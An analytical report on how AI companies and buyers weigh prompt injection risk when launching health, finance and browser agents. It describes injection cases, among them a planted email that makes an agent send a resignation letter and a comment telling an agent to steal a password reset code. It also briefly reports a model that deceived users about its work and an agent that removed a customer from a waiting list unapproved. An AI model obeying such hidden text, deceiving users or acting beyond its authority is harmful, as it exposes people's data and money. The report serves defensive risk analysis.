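Microsoft has so far kept the kind of barrier that OpenAI removed. On 12 March, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) announced a waitlist in *Introducing Copilot Health* for a service that can draw on records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers. They said its data and conversations would be isolated from the general Copilot assistant. By August, Microsoft had opened a preview to US subscribers of Microsoft 365 personal plans. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* still promised that the service would store its data separately and would not share health conversations with Copilot. Copilot Health can, however, review a new user's earlier Copilot chats about their health once, if the user allows it.

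Microsoft's example shows that a large company can offer connected records without opening them to every chat. However, Microsoft gives no figure comparable to OpenAI's 70 per cent, so the example is not evidence that users like the arrangement. The product is also still a preview, and ChatGPT Health was isolated at that stage too.

Microsoft also cites certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for which an independent body checked how the company builds and governs the service. The certification is evidence of an orderly process, but it is not a test of whether a hidden instruction can extract a patient's records.

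Google was slower to offer a dedicated health product. Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* that Google partnered in October 2025 with b.well, which also supplies OpenAI's connection to medical records, but had not unveiled a set of health features for its Gemini chatbot by March. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in January, the same week as OpenAI's first launch.

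### Claude for Chrome's year of testing

Anthropic took a year to release its browser assistant generally, and it published more of its reasoning about injection than OpenAI did for health or finance. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic wanted testers whose setups were not sensitive, blocked the assistant from financial sites, and had it ask before purchases and other risky actions. It reported that attacks still succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time with its new safeguards. It wrote that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wanted to get attack success rates "much closer to zero".

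In November, Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* attributes the decision partly to a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, that was more resistant to injection, and to better safeguards. Anthropic called even a 1 per cent attack success rate a meaningful risk. It extended the beta to all paid plans in December, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. Anthropic announced the full release on 26 August 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and said its defences against injection had given it the confidence to go ahead.

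Of these companies, Anthropic came closest to documenting a decision to accept the risk. It named a condition, measured its progress and cited the results when it widened access. But it never gave a number for "much closer to zero", and its measurements depended heavily on the test. By August 2026, it had a harder test, with stronger attacks from professional testers. On that test, attacks succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, so the version Anthropic had used to justify a wider release was much easier to attack than its earlier results suggested.

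Newer models do far better on the harder test, and with all the safeguards on, no attacks succeed against most of them. Anthropic could not have known in November how its model would fare against attacks it had not yet collected. A company that decides to launch based on this year's results cannot know that about its own model either.

Anthropic loosened some restrictions as the results improved. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude now asks permission before opening a financial site, whereas the pilot blocked such sites entirely. In the newer version of the extension's side panel, Claude by default carries out actions that its own checks rate as low-risk and stops only for the rest. Anthropic has accepted the risk of letting customers use the extension to manage financial accounts or process medical information, though it still strongly advises against both.

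The general release also came six weeks after The Hacker News found that the extension still contained the flaw Manifold Security had reported in May. Anthropic's announcement focuses on instructions hidden in web content and does not mention the flaw. A launch decision based only on injection tests would not have accounted for the flaw, because it was in the extension's code.

### What pilots and layers can show

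All these companies released their products in stages, which limits the harm if something goes wrong. Anthropic also argues that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make. But a pilot is a poor way to find out how often criminals will attack, because a thousand testers give them little incentive.

A pilot can pass without incident and still be followed by serious losses after launch. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers a successful attack each month. A three-month pilot with 1,000 people would average 0.03 incidents, so its organisers would almost certainly see none. At the same rate, a service with ten million connected users would average 100 incidents a month. The true rate is unknown and could well rise with the number of users, since a popular product is a better target.

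Companies quickly learn from pilots how people like to use a product. The main finding OpenAI published from its health pilot was about convenience, and the company removed a barrier in response. A company that learns about inconvenience within weeks, and about theft only much later if at all, will tend to relax its safeguards even if it takes both seriously.

OpenAI has also changed the restrictions on its general-purpose agents. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, at launch asked for confirmation before sending an email, had a mode that paused work when the user became inactive, and refused to make financial transfers. It also kept no memory during agent sessions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to the product's replacement, ChatGPT Work, which can stay signed in to websites between tasks. Dots carry memory from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has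 kept some limits on actions while widening access to data. Work still asks before it completes a payment, and the bank connection still can't change anything in an account.

The companies also rely on several layers of safeguards. Anthropic, for example, uses probes and an action classifier in addition to its model's own training. If two layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in 100 gets through both, but if the same attacks fool both layers, one in ten does. Skilled attackers look for attacks that fool every layer, and the researchers behind EchoLeak wrote one email that passed both of Microsoft's safeguards. Extra layers help, but multiplying their failure rates overstates a product's safety.

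### Whether injection has ever stopped a launch

OpenAI has stated formal conditions for releasing a model, but they cover dangers other than prompt injection. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early agent that worked in a web browser, includes a scorecard for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and the model's autonomy. Under OpenAI's rules, it could release a model only if the model scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The document lists prompt injection separately, as a specific area of risk without a score, so a model could pass the formal test for release however easily strangers could hijack it.

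The other conditions on record are vague. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that OpenAI planned to offer Operator to more subscribers once it was confident in the agent's "safety and usability at scale". Like Anthropic's "much closer to zero", this condition lets the company decide later what counts as enough. The companies may have set the risk tolerance that NIST calls for, but none of the launch records discussed here gives a rate of successful attacks, or a number of victims, that would stop a release.

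A numerical threshold would be of little use without a fixed method of testing. If Anthropic had promised to expand only when attacks succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time, Opus 4.5 would have passed in November 2025 and failed badly on the later test. A better commitment would also specify how many attempts the attacker gets, whether it can adapt, and who runs the test. It would also set out what happens to a product already on sale when a harder test produces a worse result.

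Prompt injection seems to have delayed one launch, that of OpenAI's Operator. A January 2025 update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) cited a report by The Information that concern about prompt injection had held the agent back. The length of the delay is unclear, because Bloomberg had already reported in November that OpenAI was aiming for January. OpenAI released Operator without waiting for a solution, as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the US, and listed prompt injection among the risks.

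The same article quotes OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who criticised Anthropic for releasing an agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing so. Fear of criticism may restrain companies even when they have no formal threshold, but the effect probably weakens once every competitor offers a similar product.

OpenAI has not said why the wider release of ChatGPT Health slipped from weeks to months, so it may not have been another delay over safety. When the company withdrew its Atlas browser in August 2026, it said it was moving Atlas's functions into ChatGPT and Codex, so the ability to act on websites remained.

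Superhuman made the clearest withdrawal over prompt injection so far, but it was temporary and came in response to a working exploit in a product already on sale.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises an article in Platformer. The next day, the company launched its Dots agent on the older GPT-6 Astra. The case makes it harder to argue that commercial pressure prevents companies from stopping a release. But OpenAI had another model ready, whereas a company that refused to launch because of prompt injection would have no immune model to use instead.

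### OpenAI's comparison with scams

In December 2025 OpenAI defended continuing to offer AI agents even though prompt injection, like scams, may never be fully "solved". It argued that a company can still find attacks before criminals do, block them quickly and make each new one more expensive to develop.

OpenAI supported this argument by describing an automated attacker it had trained against Atlas. The attacker writes a hidden instruction and tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act in response. It revises the instruction several times before settling on a final version. In one case, it planted an email in a user's inbox containing an instruction for the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive. OpenAI used discoveries like this to train a more resistant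 model, which it then released to all Atlas users.

OpenAI believes it can stay ahead of attackers because it has more computing power than most of them and can see reasoning that its models do not show to the public. These are real advantages, but Radware's researchers used the reasoning that ChatGPT did display to help them get past its defences. OpenAI also promised speed, but it published its account only six days after its slow fix for ZombieAgent. The system it described was designed mainly for attacks that OpenAI finds itself, so it may work faster on those.

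The economic argument is sound for criminals who want money. If an attack reaches N inboxes, succeeds in a share p of them and earns v from each success, it is profitable when

N × p × v > C,

where C is the cost of developing and sending it. Better training lowers p and raises C, and a quick patch reduces N. At a million inboxes, a success rate of 0.1 per cent and $5 from each victim, the attacker earns $5,000, so a development cost of $10,000 would make the attack pointless.

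The argument is weaker when an attacker wants one person's data. An abusive former partner, a business rival or a foreign intelligence service may value a single inbox or medical history at far more than $10,000, and some don't expect to profit. Making attacks more expensive protects the average user much better than it protects someone with a determined enemy.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. People can learn to recognise scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work, which only the developer can fix. The Decoder argues that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do. It concludes that sensitive uses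 such as banking are hard to justify until someone fixes the flaw.

Copies of an AI model fail in more similar ways than people do. A scam that fools one person usually fails on the next, who has different habits and suspicions, but a prompt injection that works on one copy of a model may work on a large share of the others. However, a developer can update every copy at once, which nobody can do for people.

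The best reply is that the comparison is about how to manage a weakness, whatever caused it. Banks expect somebody to be fooled, so they cap transfers, require a second approval and monitor accounts rather than relying on educating staff and customers to stop fraud. OpenAI's later advice to treat an agent like a customer service worker with limited authority follows the same logic. On this view, the comparison gives the company more responsibility, because it decides what the agent can access and do.

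That reply is convincing as a guide to engineering. It fits the read-only bank connection well, but it fits the health launch less well because OpenAI widened what a deceived agent could reach. The comparison also doesn't settle whether a company should launch at all. Society tolerates scams because it can't do without telephones and email, but an AI company can choose not to connect a mailbox to a patient's records. To justify connecting them, it has to show that the benefits are worth the risk.

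What the companies tell users partly supports The Decoder's worry about responsibility. OpenAI's post ends by advising users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for what Claude does in their browser. This advice is reasonable, but users can't inspect the hidden text, retrain the model or change how the product separates their data.

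### The benefits companies cite

The companies' main evidence of benefit is demand. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week and more than 200 million ask it about money every month. Microsoft's consumer products answer over 50 million health questions a day. Nolan describes a Microsoft analysis of 500,000 Copilot conversations, which found that personal health questions rose sharply in the evening and overnight, when few clinics are open. One in seven of those questions concerned someone else, such as a child or parent.

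These figures show that people want help, often when no professional is available. They don't measure the benefit of connecting an account, because almost all of these people asked their questions without connecting one. That benefit depends on how much the connection improves the answers.

A permanent connection to health records probably helps some people a lot. One early tester told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned scattered records of several overlapping conditions into a clear timeline and summaries to share with a physical therapist. Without the connection, this would mean downloading documents from several patient portals and explaining them again in each new chat. A person with one puzzling blood test gains much less, since they can upload that result by itself.

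Satisfaction among testers chosen by the company is weak evidence, and so are surveys by its partners. The Next Web cites research by Plaid, which supplies the bank connections. In that research, 64 per cent of people who had used AI for their finances said it made them better at evaluating financial products, but people's opinions of their own ability are a poor measure of the decisions they make.

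Independent tests of quality have been less favourable. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* describes a study of 60 clinical scenarios in which the first version of ChatGPT Health missed about 52 per cent of the cases that physicians classed as emergencies, often advising patients to stay at home. OpenAI has since changed the models and reports that they are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care, so the figure may no longer hold. But an ordinary mistake can harm a patient even when no attacker is involved, and this risk also counts against the benefits.

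Most of the strongest examples, such as comparing test results over time or preparing for an appointment, would work just as well in a separate space without email. The July change let users get such answers in any chat and brought smaller gains, such as restaurant suggestions that account for a dietary restriction. OpenAI has published no estimate of how much these additions improved anyone's health, though they are the benefits that have to outweigh the risk of removing the barrier.

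## How hospitals, banks and other buyers decide

AI companies do not publish a maximum acceptable rate of successful attacks, so a hospital or bank that connects one of their models to its own records has to set one. Its patients or customers seldom have a say in that decision. Security agencies offer these organisations plenty of advice, some of it strict enough to rule out much of what AI vendors sell.

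### What security agencies advise

The strictest advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. They also suggest considering more ordinary alternatives, such as abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it.

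Taken literally, this rules out connecting an agent to medical records, and probably to most work inboxes, since most contain something sensitive. But the agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as having a person approve the deletion of critical records. A hospital could therefore read the document either as prohibiting these connections or as guidance on making them carefully.

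The NCSC's David C leaves more to the buyer's judgment, advising only against uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also tells buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He endorses a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's message should not be able to search a hospital's records if the hospital would not let the stranger search them.

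The NCSC has since issued more general guidance, which encourages organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August it added interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organisations to name who is responsible for an agent, to be able to halt it immediately, and not to rely solely on the model's built-in safeguards. It also wants them to keep reassessing whether the agent's autonomy suits their risk tolerance. Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

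The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its limit in August, this time for individuals, after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The directorate blames a misaligned goal, not an attacker, but an attacker who hijacked an agent with access to a hospital's waiting list could remove patients in the same way.

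In the United States, NIST was still gathering evidence in early 2026. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the agency announced plans to adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. When NIST published draft AI security guidance in December, Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni complained to SiliconANGLE (2025) that it did not cover systems in which one AI directs another. In January, NIST (2026) asked developers and users of agents how to constrain and monitor what an agent can reach. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, summarizes the replies, which NIST intends to use in developing voluntary guidelines. Because the guidelines would be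 voluntary, American hospitals would still have to decide for themselves which uses to give up.

NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) assesses AI deployment across the public sector and will inform a revision of the country's security guidance for public bodies. The revision may give Irish public hospitals more specific help.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

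In December 2025, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, went further than the agencies, but only on AI browsers. Its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. In NIST's terms, this is advice to avoid the risk.

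Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, agrees that the risks are poorly understood but doubts that blanket bans will last. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, he recommends assessing the AI service behind each browser. That would let an employer permit a well-restricted product, but unlike a ban, it requires expertise that a small clinic may not have.

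The ban has also become harder to apply. Gartner defines an AI browser by two features, according to Thurrott's *Gartner*, and one of them is a sidebar that can summarise the page on screen. An employer that blocked Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser in December would not have blocked the agents now in ChatGPT and Chrome, or Anthropic's browser extension. Gartner also set no end date for the ban and no test that a browser could pass, so an employer that follows it should set its own date to review it.

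It is harder to establish how many employers follow such advice. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, in which 87 per cent said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. Darktrace sells security products, so it benefits from alarm about threats. The figure also concerns attackers' use of AI, so respondents whose organisations use no agents could still agree. A more useful survey would cover which data an organisation's agents can read, who approved that access, and what incidents followed, though respondents could report only the incidents they had noticed.

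### How an organisation formally accepts a risk

Organisations usually record these decisions in a risk register, which lists each risk's estimated likelihood and impact, the chosen response and a named owner. The owner accepts a risk by signing its entry. The entry lists compensating controls, which make up for a protection the organisation cannot have (here, a model that always ignores hidden instructions). It also includes an expiry date, after which the acceptance lapses unless the owner renews it, and the events that trigger an earlier review.

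An agent's owner should be someone who can switch it off and answers for the consequences. For an agent that handles patient messages, that is more likely to be the medical director than the head of IT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define ownership in their policies and to rate each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A bank, for example, can sometimes reverse a mistaken payment but can't undo a data leak.

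Reversing a payment also depends on somebody noticing it. The agencies describe a hypothetical organisation whose purchasing agent has broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

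Expiry dates need to be short because the products change quickly. After 53 days, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT asks for permission to use health data, so even a three-month acceptance would have outlasted the safeguard it relied on. A new model, connector, default setting or published exploit should also trigger a review. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls too, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

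### A hospital that wants an agent to sort patient messages

Suppose a hospital receives 200,000 messages a year through its patient portal. It wants an agent to read them, consult patients' records, rank the messages by urgency and reply to the routine ones. In the simplest version, the agent handles messages in batches, can open any patient's record and sends replies without approval. It therefore has all three parts of Willison's trifecta. A patient could hide text in a message to move it to the front of the queue, much as the job applicant did with the CV, and a thief could try to extract other people's records.

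The hospital first has to estimate how likely a successful attack is, which HIPAA's risk analysis rule would require of an American hospital anyway. The likelihood depends on how many malicious messages arrive and what share of them work. The hospital can only guess at the first number, and published tests give very different values for the second. The table uses the earlier formula for repeated attempts to show the chance of at least one successful attack in a year, at three success rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1.

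| Success rate per message | 5 malicious messages a year | 500 malicious messages a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (fixed attacks, no probes) | 0.5% | 39% |
| 12.8% (stronger trained attacker, with probes) | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 56.9% (stronger trained attacker, no probes) | 99% | Almost 100% |

The estimates run from one in 200 to near certainty. At 500 messages a year, Anthropic's probes make almost no difference to the chance that the stronger attacker succeeds at least once. None of these tests was designed around patients' messages, and the two higher rates come from coding tasks that an older model mostly handled. Results can vary this much even for a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly over 200 attempts when it operated a screen but resisted all 200 in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. If a hospital relies on one figure from a vendor's report, its choice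 of figure largely determines its conclusion.

Many organisations score a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If 1 means a chance below 1 per cent a year and 5 means above 90 per cent, the likelihood here could be anything from 1 to 5, with or without probes. A hospital has much more control over the impact. If its board tolerates scores of up to 10, the hospital would have to keep the impact at 2 or below to allow for a likelihood of 5.

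| Harm | Score before controls | Main control | Score after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a stranger another patient's record | 5–25 | It can open only the sender's record and reply only to the sender | 1–5 |
| Text in one message changes how the agent ranks others | 5–25 | It handles each message in a separate session | 2–10 |
| Text in an attached letter makes the agent rank an urgent message as routine | 5–25 | A nurse reads every message within four hours | 3–15 |

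The first two risks fall within the board's tolerance however likely an attack is, because ordinary software limits what a deceived agent can reach. Patients can still exaggerate the urgency of their own messages, as they already do by telephone. The third risk may exceed that tolerance, because a patient having a heart attack could be left waiting four hours. The hospital could avoid this by sending any message with an attachment straight to a nurse. The medical director might then sign the entry for six months.

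These controls make the agent less useful. It cannot look up a child's record when a parent writes from their own account, and it saves the nurses less time because they still have to read everything.

The low scores also assume that the controls work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar agent that sorts customer support requests. In their example, the organisation adds another company's scheduling component and checks the component's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the hospital would have to check access for every message. Restrictions on outside connections can also fail. VentureBeat reports that PromptArmor got confidential files out of Claude Cowork through Anthropic's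 own web address, which the product's restrictions allowed.

Ordinary mistakes need their own entry in the register. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises a Princeton submission arguing that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable. An agent that handles 200,000 messages a year at that level would make between two and 200 errors, not counting any caused by attackers.

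Even with every control in place, the hospital would go against the six agencies' advice, because patients' messages are sensitive and sorting them is not a low-risk task. An honest register entry would record this and explain why the hospital thinks the benefit justifies it. If staff cannot write that explanation, they could limit the agent to handling requests to change appointments.

### Insurance and contracts

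The hospital could try to transfer some of the remaining risk to an insurer or the vendor, but either would pay only for events covered by the policy or contract. Prompt injection fits poorly into existing incident categories. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not suit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. NIST's *AI incident response sketching problem space* proposes handling attacks on AI separately from AI malfunctions and misuse, but a hijacked agent could belong in both groups.

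An insurance policy that covers only "unauthorised access" could have the same gap, because the hospital authorised the agent. The hospital should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that a hijacked agent counts as a security incident and that no AI exclusion applies. A bank would also need to know whether its policy treats a payment made by its hijacked agent as fraud or as the bank's mistake.

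Contracts with vendors can limit compensation too. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, a breach that costs $5 million leaves the hospital to cover $4.8 million. The vendor can also argue that it disclosed the weakness before the hospital signed.

Contract terms that give the buyer information may therefore be more useful than a promise of compensation. VentureBeat advises security chiefs to ask vendors for attack success rates for each way an agent works, including after repeated attempts. It also recommends independent testing before deployment, and 30 days of checking the vendor's claims against the results before giving an agent more to do. A hospital's contract could give it the right to run such tests and to receive advance notice of new models and defaults. The contract could also require the vendor to keep activity logs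 and report any exploit that affected the hospital's accounts. If a vendor fixes a flaw silently, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, a customer without such a clause might never know to check whether its data was stolen.

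## What companies tell users about the risk

A hospital can require test results and advance notice in its contract with an AI company, but a patient who connects medical records to ChatGPT must rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish. OpenAI is much more frank about prompt injection in its security posts than on the pages that introduce its health and finance features.

When OpenAI released the Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", as Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later, OpenAI listed prompt injection among the most significant risks it defended against in Atlas.

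### Health and finance

OpenAI does not use the term "prompt injection" in its July 2026 announcement of Health in ChatGPT. It promises that extra safeguards will check whether any sharing of health data matches the user's request, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT might share data without being asked. Most readers would probably assume the reason is ordinary mistakes, which OpenAI does warn about in the announcement.

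OpenAI's help page, as it stood in early November, repeats the description of the safeguards almost word for word and again leaves out the term "prompt injection". The only hint is in a menu with four permission settings: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions (the default) and allow all actions. OpenAI marks the last one "elevated risk". On a separate page, *Elevated Risk labels*, it explains that features with this label carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and that the most common of these is prompt injection. OpenAI therefore warns only those health users who consider the loosest setting and then look up what its label means.

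OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the general help page for services such as Google Drive, says that allowing all actions carries elevated risk because ChatGPT may act without another confirmation. This explanation is true but doesn't mention attackers, so it gives users who trust ChatGPT's judgment little reason to worry. The page also explains that a new Gmail message can start a task and that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its web searches. It doesn't add that a stranger could put instructions in the message, or that a search can leak private data.

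Putting the label on actions makes some sense, because connecting medical records does not by itself send data anywhere. But patients connect their records once, and that is probably the only time most of them will think about the decision. The danger afterward depends on what else ChatGPT can read and do in the same chat.

OpenAI was a little more cautious in January, when it told users on the help page for the first version of ChatGPT Health to connect medical records only if they were comfortable having that information in ChatGPT. That sentence is missing from the November page, although far more of ChatGPT can now use the records.

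OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the parties to whom the company may disclose health data, including its suppliers, the authorities and third parties with whom the user chooses to share it. The list does not include attackers who trick ChatGPT into disclosing data. This omission is not unusual, because privacy notices normally describe what a company does with data on purpose, but a patient who read the whole notice would not learn about this risk. The patient would also have to keep rereading the notice to catch changes. In July OpenAI ruled out training on health conversations, but the version dated 19 November permits it unless the user's settings forbid it.

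OpenAI does not mention prompt injection in its finance texts either. Its May announcement and its help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, instead list what ChatGPT cannot do with a connected account, such as move money, pay bills or make trades. This is more useful than a vague warning because it rules out some of the worst outcomes. But the list covers only losses of money, not privacy, and applies only to the Finances feature. Elsewhere in its help pages, OpenAI describes plugins that let ChatGPT start financial transactions, each of which the user must confirm separately with the provider.

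Microsoft's announcement of Copilot Health (Gross et al.) similarly describes isolation, encryption, access controls and an outside certification, but does not mention prompt injection. The omission matters less than it does for ChatGPT because Microsoft keeps health records separate from its general assistant.

Both companies emphasise encryption, and OpenAI also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. These measures protect against someone who steals a password or breaks into a database. None of the protections the companies recommend in these announcements makes users safer from injection through hidden instructions, because the assistant is already logged in and has to read the records in decrypted form.

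### Browser agents

Users of browser agents get much clearer warnings. On its safety page for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic calls injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser. It gives the example of an email with invisible instructions for Claude to copy the user's bank statements into a document, and says that "the risk is not zero". In August 2025, Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be fatally flawed. Two days later, he credited Anthropic for devoting most of its pilot announcement to security risks.

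Anthropic's safety page also gives users an attack success rate, which companies rarely do. The rate is below 0.08 per cent, but it is hard to interpret. It seems to be for Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer the newest model, and it probably comes from a retired test. The page describes testing that "combines known effective attack techniques", which closely matches Anthropic's November 2025 description of its browser test. By August 2026, no attack in that test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one. With every safeguard on, the newer models do about as well on the harder test, so the published rate is not badly misleading, but users can't tell that from the safety page.

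OpenAI also warned users of its browser agents. In its launch text for Atlas, which Willison quoted, OpenAI conceded that the safeguards "don't eliminate every risk" and told people to monitor what the agent did. On the help page for ChatGPT agent, it gave the example of a user who asks the agent to check their calendar and email and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site.

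OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI added many of the same abilities to its Chrome extension, which has about seven million users. ChatGPT can now read a user's open tabs and, in Work mode, send messages and fill in forms on sites where the user is signed in, including Gmail. One of OpenAI's plainest warnings is therefore on a page about a discontinued product, where users of the replacement have little reason to look.

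The table compares these texts. The third column records whether the company concedes that an attack could still succeed.

| Text | Names prompt injection | Concedes attacks could succeed | Gives a success rate | Main advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT health, announcement (July 2026) | No | No | No | Choose when ChatGPT may use the records |
| ChatGPT health, help page (early November 2026) | No | No, but marks one setting "elevated risk" | No | Choose a permission setting |
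| ChatGPT health, privacy notice (November 2026) | No | No | No | Manage connections, memories and training |
| ChatGPT finance, announcement (May 2026) | No | No | No | Turn on multi-factor authentication |
| ChatGPT finance, help page | No | No | No | Consult a professional before big decisions |
| ChatGPT connected apps, help page | No | No, but says one setting carries elevated risk | No | Review requests before approving them |
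| OpenAI's page on risk labels | Yes | Yes | No | Turn on labelled features only if comfortable with the risk |
| ChatGPT agent, help page (product withdrawn) | Yes | Yes | No | Enable few apps, avoid vague requests, stop suspicious tasks |
| Claude in Chrome, safety page | Yes | Yes | Below 0.08% | Avoid medical and financial uses; keep to trusted sites |
| Claude in Chrome, general release (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | 0% to 0.3% with all safeguards, depending on the model | Switch to manual approval if preferred |
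| Copilot Health, announcement (March 2026) | No | No | No | Disconnect sources or delete data at any time |

What companies tell users about prompt injection varies more by product than by company. OpenAI mentioned the risk to people whose agent browsed the web, but not to people connecting their medical history. The omission might have made sense in January, when ChatGPT Health kept medical records separate from email, but OpenAI removed that separation in July without adding a warning to the announcement.

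### Whether a patient could follow the advice

OpenAI's user guide *Understanding prompt injections* recommends limiting what an agent can access, checking its actions before confirming them and giving it explicit instructions. OpenAI admits that these steps may not prevent every attack. It wrote the guide with web tasks in mind, and much of the advice is hard to apply to medical records.

Limiting access is the most effective of these steps, because an assistant cannot leak data it cannot reach. But OpenAI's example is to use Atlas in logged-out mode, which no longer exists and would not help a patient anyway, because connecting records requires signing in to the clinic's portal. A patient could disconnect Gmail before asking about a test result, or keep medical records in one ChatGPT account and email in another. OpenAI's health help page suggests a separate account, but only for researching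 someone else's health. Anthropic suggests a separate browser profile with no access to banking or healthcare accounts. All of these would work, but users would lose the convenience that led OpenAI to open the records to every chat.

Both companies also tell people to rely on trusted sites. In a statement quoted by Willison, Stuckey recommended Atlas's logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". This is sensible for a bank's website but not for email, because even on a trustworthy site like Gmail, strangers write much of the content. Anthropic goes further and strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome on sites that contain other people's personal information, which describes almost every inbox. Taken literally, that advice rules out a ready-made task that has come with the extension and reads the user's Gmail. Anthropic also gives drafting replies to email as an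 example of an everyday request.

A patient who wants to compare two cholesterol results can easily give explicit instructions. These probably help, since Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when a request doesn't specify what the agent should do. But Health also works without being asked, and then the patient has no instruction to make more specific. ChatGPT can send an update when new records arrive or when it detects a trend, and in ordinary chats it determines when health data is relevant.

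Checking confirmations helps only if the agent asks for them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may show a card describing an action before it runs, and lists sharing health or financial information among the actions that may need review. A patient who reads the card could notice an unfamiliar recipient. But under the default setting ChatGPT reads the records without asking, and no card appears when a summary leaves out an abnormal result. The card can also include a button that allows future low-risk actions without asking, which makes it easy for users who are supposed to check carefully to stop checking.

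Anthropic asks users to stop a task if Claude brings up unrelated topics or opens unexpected sites. This might catch a clumsy attack, but victims of ShadowLeak would have seen nothing unusual, because the attack sent the data from OpenAI's servers. Willison, quoted in VentureBeat, objects to similar advice for Claude Cowork because he does not think it is fair to tell non-programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection.

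OpenAI offers a stronger protection called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that it limits or turns off features an attacker could use to extract data, including live web access, images in answers and agent mode. Browsing works only from stored copies of pages, so no request reaches an attacker's server. These limits are fixed in software and do not depend on the model spotting an attack. But the mode also restricts live connectors, so a user may lose some of the connections they wanted to protect.

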